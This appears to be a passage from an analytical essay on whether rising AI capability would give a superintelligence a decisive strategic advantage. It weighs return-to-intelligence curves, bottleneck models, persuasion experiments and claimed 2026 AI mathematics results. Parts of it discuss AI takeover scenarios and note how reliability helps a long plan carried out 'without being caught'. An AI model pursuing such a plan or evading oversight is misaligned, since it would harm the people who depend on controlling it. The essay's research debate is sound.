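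Each model would hold some conversations without limits and others limited to human length and speed. The unlimited conversations would measure the total return to ability, and the limited ones would show whether more capable models choose better arguments. Participants should all start opposed to the position, because people who already agree can't be persuaded much further, which could make the return curve look flat. In Hackenburg's data, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who were fairly opposed at the start and 3.7 among those who were fairly favourable.

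Judging by the margins of error in Hackenburg's data, about 1,200 limited conversations per model would be enough to measure the total gain from the weakest model to the strongest to within about 1.4 points, if the return curve is roughly a straight line. Defenders could predict a gain of at least 4 points, as much as the AI got from writing at full length and speed, while critics could predict a gain of less than 2.

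Researchers should also offer participants the £50 swap, because opinions are a poor guide to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that a model's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. If more capable models changed more opinions but did not get more people to swap, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would look much stronger.

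The researchers could test whether a lead in persuasion is decisive by giving half the participants an AI adviser that reads the conversation and comments on it. They could then use weaker and weaker advisers until the persuader started to succeed again. If an adviser several doublings behind the persuader could still protect people, the lead would give little advantage over anyone with such an adviser.

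## Extrapolating from known returns to ability

An experiment on persuasion can measure returns only up to the most capable model it includes. Claims about a decisive strategic advantage concern machines well beyond that point, so they require extending a return curve past the data, as does the claim that the curve goes flat.

### Two curves that fit the same people

Let z be a person's ability in standard deviations above the human mean, and let an average person's success be 1. Here are two possible return curves:

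A(z) = e^(0.3z)

B(z) = 50 / (1 + 49e^(−0.3z))

| Ability z | Success on curve A | Success on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.407 | 0.411 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.46 | 2.39 |
| 5 | 4.48 | 4.19 |
| 10 | 20.1 | 14.5 |
| 20 | 403 | 44.6 |
| 30 | 8,103 | 49.7 |

Between −3 and +3, which covers all but about 0.3% of people, the curves differ by less than 3%. At +20 they differ by a factor of nine. A's growth rate is constant, while B's is 0.3 × (1 − B/50), which falls as B approaches 50. The slowdown is 2% for an average person, 5% at +3 and 89% at +20. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that exponential growth often turns out to be the start of an S-curve, because a term that was too small to notice comes to dominate.

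More data on humans would be of limited help. If people of equal ability typically differ in success by a factor of 2.7, researchers would need data on about 2.6 million people to detect the slight bend that distinguishes B from an exponential curve. A tax office has that many records, but a test that was off by 0.4 IQ points at the extremes would produce a bend of the same size.

A low ceiling is much easier to rule out. If B levelled off at 5 instead of 50, about 40,000 people would be enough. Chollet's threshold, an IQ of 130 (z = 2), is lower still, and there is evidence against it. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed Americans who scored in the top 1% in mathematics at about age 13. The top quarter of this group went on to earn more doctorates and patents than the bottom quarter, so success in science keeps rising with ability among very able people. But even at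 +4, A and B differ by only about 4%.

Hardly anyone thinks curve A could hold forever, so the dispute is about how high the ceiling is. A high ceiling for one mind isn't enough for a decisive advantage. At +20 on curve A, a machine does the work of 403 average people, far less than eight billion people can do. If the output of copies simply adds up, a million such machines would do the work of 403 million people on curve A and 45 million on curve B.

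Either data from outside the human range or a mechanism that fixes the curve's shape could distinguish between the curves.

### Chimpanzees and the growth of the human brain

Chimpanzees are an obvious source of data from outside the human range. On the MIRI site, Yudkowsky asks Chollet why the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets doesn't show that no human can walk on the Moon. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the best members of a species as the limit of what minds can do.

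The comparison with chimpanzees can't separate A from B, though, because chimpanzees are below the human range, and the two curves never differ by more than about 2% anywhere below the human mean. At −20, A gives 0.00248 and B gives 0.00253. Comparisons with chimpanzees or mice can show that returns were steep on the way up to humans, but a ceiling far above humans would barely affect these comparisons.

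It is also unclear how much of the human lead over chimpanzees comes from individual brains. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sets out this objection at length. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn. Crediting more of the lead to population size and writing leaves less to credit to better brains. If most of the lead came from crossing a threshold into language and shared knowledge, a machine can't get the same gain by crossing that threshold again.

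Yudkowsky replies that these causes depend on one another. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills from brain to brain, they probably wouldn't understand linear algebra in a million years. He also doubts that humans, as such a young species, are already 99% of the way over the threshold, and suggests the figure might be 10% or 0.03%. People can't copy a complete skill from one head to another, but machines may be able to. He concedes, though, that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a claim that some gain was a one-time event.

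Evolution changed ability, numbers and communication together, but AI developers can vary them separately. They could compare a thousand copies of a weaker model with one copy of a stronger model, first letting the weaker copies share notes and then forbidding it. If the weaker copies matched the stronger model only when they could share notes, that would support the objection. If they fell short in both cases, that would suggest individual ability matters more than the objection implies.

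Yudkowsky uses brain size to infer whether returns were rising or falling as humans evolved. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation had let an early human do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection should then have favoured a smaller brain to save energy. Brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky concludes that improvements in how the brain worked made extra brain tissue more valuable, and that returns can't have been falling off sharply over those few million years.

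This is reasonable evidence that returns held up as far as the human level, but he admits in a footnote that they may have levelled off more recently. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, and some people with unusually large heads were born without their mothers dying, so the size of the birth canal may not fully explain why brains stopped growing. The argument also measures returns by the number of surviving children, and Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann had only one child.

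Competition among early humans could also have made brains grow without benefiting the species much. Trees in a forest grow tall to avoid being shaded by their neighbours, though they could all get the same light if they all stayed short. If early humans mainly used their brains to outwit each other, brain growth is weak evidence about returns to intelligence in science or engineering. It is better evidence about returns in contests between rivals, which matter more for gaining a decisive advantage.

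Yudkowsky also argues that if returns had been diminishing, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. Many animals are poisonous, for example, and none has gained a large enough lead from it to take over. But several human species were alive 100,000 years ago, and ours may have driven out the others with only a small lead. If so, the gap between humans and chimpanzees looks large partly because the species in between died out.

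### Success against computing power

Computers provide data above the human range as well as below it, and they let researchers change one input and see what happens. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), combines three trends into a measure called effective compute. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending by about 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. Effective compute therefore grows about 11.25 times a year, which the report rounds down to 10.

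If effective compute grows tenfold a year, they think capability could grow by the same amount each year, grow tenfold each year, or do something in between. The first happens if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of capability, and the second if capability is proportional to effective compute.

Much of the uncertainty is about how to measure capability, which is also a problem for Elo ratings. A percentage score on a test must flatten as it approaches 100%, even if the model is still improving. Time horizons have no such limit. Ord compares METR's time horizon to the average time a machine runs between failures, which can grow indefinitely as the machine's reliability approaches 100%.

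Suppose a model has the same chance of getting each hour of a task right, and one mistake ruins the task.

| Chance of getting each hour right | 50% time horizon | Chance of completing a 500-hour plan |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 hours | practically zero |
| 99% | 69 hours | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 hours | 61% |

In the first column, progress seems to be levelling off, and in the second it is exponential. The third barely changes until the last improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which turns near-certain failure into probable success. That last step is of little use to someone who needs an answer to a single question, but it greatly helps someone trying to carry out a long plan without being caught. The return to ability therefore depends on how long the plan is and whether the planner can correct mistakes along the way.

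Sceptics can reply that computing power usually has to grow exponentially to produce steady gains. Yudkowsky works through a version of this argument in which an AI's gain from w units of mental work is the logarithm of w. With 1,000 units, it gains 6.9 units of ability. If it then works with 1,006.9 units, its gain rises only to 6.91, so self-improvement fizzles out almost at once.

He answers that the evolution of the human brain is evidence against any rule that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. Human brains are four times as large as chimpanzee brains, not a hundred times. But evolution also improved how brains worked over millions of years. The argument shows that better methods can substitute for hardware, but not how many better methods remain.

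### Mechanisms that would fix the shape

If we understand why a curve has its shape, we need much less data to extend it. In the first self-sustaining run of Fermi's uranium pile, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times the size of the last, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the team had raised the multiplication factor by another 0.6% or so, the reaction would have stopped depending on these late neutrons and doubled every tenth of a second. The physicists couldn't have predicted this from a graph of the neutron counts, but they knew it because they understood how uranium atoms split.

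The nearest thing to this for AI is probably a bottleneck model. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research consists of many tasks, and AI can do a fraction α of them. People have to do the rest. With unlimited computing power, research capacity approaches:

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the amount of human labour, and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If σ = 0.5 and AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is 100 times what the people could do alone. At 99% it is 10,000 times. With the same σ, a limit of 50, as on curve B, would mean people still had to do about 14% of the tasks.

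This formula produces a ceiling without assuming anything about a limit to intelligence, and researchers can estimate its inputs, for example by listing the tasks in a research project and recording which ones AI completes without help. But the ceiling rises without limit as α approaches 1, so someone who expects AI to take over every task can accept the model and still reject the ceiling. Both sides would therefore need to predict which tasks AI will still need help with in, say, 2028.

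Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates a different bottleneck, the time needed to test ideas. An agent with intelligence β picks the best idea available with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas work, the chance that its next test succeeds is:

β + (1 − β)r

Suppose one idea in ten works. An agent with β = 0.9 then succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the better agent finds working ideas 4.8 times as fast. As working ideas become rarer, this advantage rises toward a maximum of 9, the ratio of the two values of β.

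In one simulation of physical research, each test took 100 times as long as in a digital setting. Even an agent that always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish, versus 9.4 in the digital setting. Approval steps also reduced the benefit of intelligence, cutting the lead of the agent with β = 0.9 over the one with β = 0.1 from 8.6 times to 2.8 times in the digital setting.

The simulation can't show that intelligence has a ceiling, because Luuk builds one into it. No agent can do better than always picking the best idea, and every agent takes equally long to run a test. But a cleverer researcher might design one experiment that settles ten questions, or build a laboratory that runs a thousand tests at once. Luuk also excludes purely digital attacks from the main argument, since software can give an answer in seconds.

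The benefit of choosing better depends on how often people already choose well. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is eventually approved. A machine that always picked drugs that would be approved would therefore get about ten times as many approvals from the same number of trials, which is the most that better choosing could achieve. To get more, it would have to run more trials, shorten them or find better drugs to test. Critics who rely on bottlenecks could collect similar figures for the steps an AI would need to take to gain power.

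Yudkowsky's general answer to bottlenecks, on the MIRI site, is that intelligent agents look for ways around them and often succeed. He points out that the world economy has kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. This is a fair reason not to treat today's bottlenecks as permanent. But a whole civilization took centuries to get around the wheat problem, so the example is better evidence that bottlenecks are eventually overcome than that they are overcome quickly.

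### The case that returns level off

In 2026 Chollet offered a new reason to expect a ceiling. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes his central claim, "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." On this view, intelligence is how efficiently a mind turns experience into the ability to handle new situations. Chollet compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which soon stops making much difference. He thinks smart people are already close enough to the optimum that a machine can't get far ahead on intelligence alone.

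A ratio like this has a maximum. If an engine turns 60% of its fuel's energy into motion, no redesign can make it more than 1.67 times as efficient. The claim that people are already near the maximum is doubtful, but it can be tested. If a machine with no relevant knowledge could learn new kinds of tasks from a tenth as many examples as the best people need, those people would be at most a tenth of the way to the optimum. AlphaGo Zero was not evidence against Chollet's claim by this measure, because it needed millions of practice games, far more than any professional could play in a lifetime.

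Chollet grants that machines will be faster and have far more memory, but says people can get most of these advantages from tools. Towell objects that writing things down is a poor substitute for considering them together. Someone can record 500 variables in a notebook, but can only think about roughly seven at a time, and some patterns appear only when all 500 are considered at once. Towell's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded where people with computers had struggled for decades.

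I think this weakens Chollet's argument less than Towell suggests. AlphaFold learned from a very large collection of protein shapes that people had already worked out in laboratories, so it isn't evidence of a better conversion ratio. Chollet could also call it a tool that people use. The important disagreement is whether machines will remain tools or act by themselves. A machine that matched people's conversion ratio, learned from a thousand times as much experience and then copied itself would be very powerful even if Chollet is right about the ball. Genewein and colleagues give this sort of reason for thinking that a plateau near the human level is unlikely, at least for large groups of AIs.

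Chaos is a firmer limit, because the mathematics gives a return curve. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely extends a useful forecast by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 days. Measuring them a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days. The curve never goes completely flat, but each additional day requires doubling the precision. Physics also prevents any forecaster, however intelligent, from measuring the starting conditions perfectly.

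Scarce data impose a similar limit. If pollsters ask 1,000 randomly chosen people a yes-or-no question, the result has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. No analyst can remove that error by thinking harder about the same answers, although a clever one might think of other evidence to use. Luuk gives the example of Archimedes, who was brilliant but couldn't have discovered relativity without measurements made two thousand years later.

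These limits apply to particular problems, and an AI can sometimes choose a different problem. People who can't forecast the weather a month ahead can still build a roof. Ord lists chaotic systems or scarce information among the limits on superintelligence, as do Genewein and colleagues, who add that knowing such limits doesn't make it easy to tell whether a given feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. The same is true of a takeover. To argue from chaos that superintelligence wouldn't be decisive, a critic needs to show that every otherwise workable plan depends on a forecast nobody can make.

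Patel makes a different kind of argument, which separates intelligence from power. Greater intelligence could keep leading to more scientific discoveries without bringing more authority. Patel also points out that today's AI systems are becoming smarter by training on valuable tasks such as coding, and excellent coders don't usually run countries. But Patel accepts that an AI could have whatever skills and ambition a successful politician has.

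Patel supports the argument by comparing people with countries, citing the economist Garett Jones. A person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, but countries' average IQs are strongly related to how well they do, partly because intelligent people make their neighbours more productive. This helps the defenders more than Patel may intend. If the main returns go to groups, an AI that can make a million copies of itself resembles a country more than a lone inventor such as Trevithick, though it would not start with a government's legitimacy.

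### Superhuman mathematics and an ordinary year

By late 2026, AI had been used to solve three problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, which was evidence from far above the human range in at least one difficult subject. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, also with a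 machine-checked proof. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes simpler proofs that researchers posted within days. An AI model also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had stood for 87 years.

Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

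Yet daily life looks much as it did. There has been no general collapse in employment, and US productivity growth has been fairly strong but not extraordinary. If a machine can solve problems that defeated the best minds for 167 years, critics can ask why it has not had a larger effect on the world.

If they call this a failed prediction, they need to say which prediction failed. The easiest one to challenge may be in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, where he wrote that a self-improving AI should either get stuck without outside help or break through into a very fast intelligence explosion, with perhaps only a narrow region of slow, steady progress in between. AI now does some of the work of building better AI, and progress has been fast without becoming an explosion. That looks more like the region in between than he led readers to expect. He can still reply that people provide plenty of outside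 help, so the prediction hasn't been fully tested. It will become harder to defend if AI does nearly all the research for several years and progress stays steady.

The mathematical result is weaker evidence about power than its fame suggests. A proof checker gives an AI quick and reliable feedback, much as the rules of Go do, and Ord warns that performance may plateau where such feedback is missing. A theorem also changes nothing physical until engineers apply it. Mathematicians had spent more than a century working out what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, so the proof confirmed many results they had already been using conditionally. Nobody should have expected it to change the world within weeks. An ordinary December in 2026 is almost equally likely whether returns to intelligence are strong or weak.

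Defenders can therefore answer that AI's lead isn't yet general and that its effects take time. Both answers are reasonable today, but defenders could keep giving them indefinitely.

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but American factories didn't get the full benefit of electricity until the 1920s, after their owners had redesigned them around electric motors. If a defender claims the same delay for AI, the claim can't be refuted until the 2060s. But electricity was delayed because people were slow to adopt a tool, whereas the usual story of a decisive advantage involves an AI that acts by itself and doesn't have to wait for people to adopt it. Luuk quotes Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days. A defender can't explain AI's weak effects so far with a forty-year delay and also expect a takeover in a week, unless they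 can say why the AI would avoid the obstacles that slow everyone else.

Cost is a better reason for a short delay, but it holds for only a few years because computing is getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year, which is a factor of 16 over two years and about 1,000 over five. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Defenders could reasonably ask for two years where the work needs only computers, and five where it needs laboratories or factories. After that, high prices would no longer explain why an ability that existed in 2026 had brought its owners so little.

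Defenders also need to limit how much breadth they require. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years, across virtually every kind of task. If defenders wait for such a system, they will learn whether the claim is true too late for the answer to be of much use. They could set a lower bar now, for example by counting AI as general once it beats the best human teams at four of these five tasks: negotiating, running a business, planning laboratory research, forecasting the effects of a decision, and breaking into well-defended computers.

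Suppose AI clears that bar, two years pass, and no business run by AI has overtaken a better-funded human rival. A defender might put the chance of this at 20% if returns to intelligence are strong and 90% if they are weak. Someone who started at 50% confidence in strong returns should then drop to about 18%. If an AI-run business did overtake such a rival, critics would have to accept that as evidence for strong returns, rather than dismiss business as too narrow a test.

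Rival businesses can usually rent the same AI, which would hide the effect of having a better one. An AI company could avoid this by giving an unreleased model to a new business and none of its competitors. If the company repeated the trial with successively better models, it could begin to tell curve A from curve B. On A, every five standard deviations of extra ability multiply success by 4.5. On B, going from 5 to 10 standard deviations multiplies it by 3.5, from 10 to 15 by 2.2, and from 15 to 20 by 1.4. The company would need at least three models, evenly spaced on a measure of ability that doesn't depend on business success.
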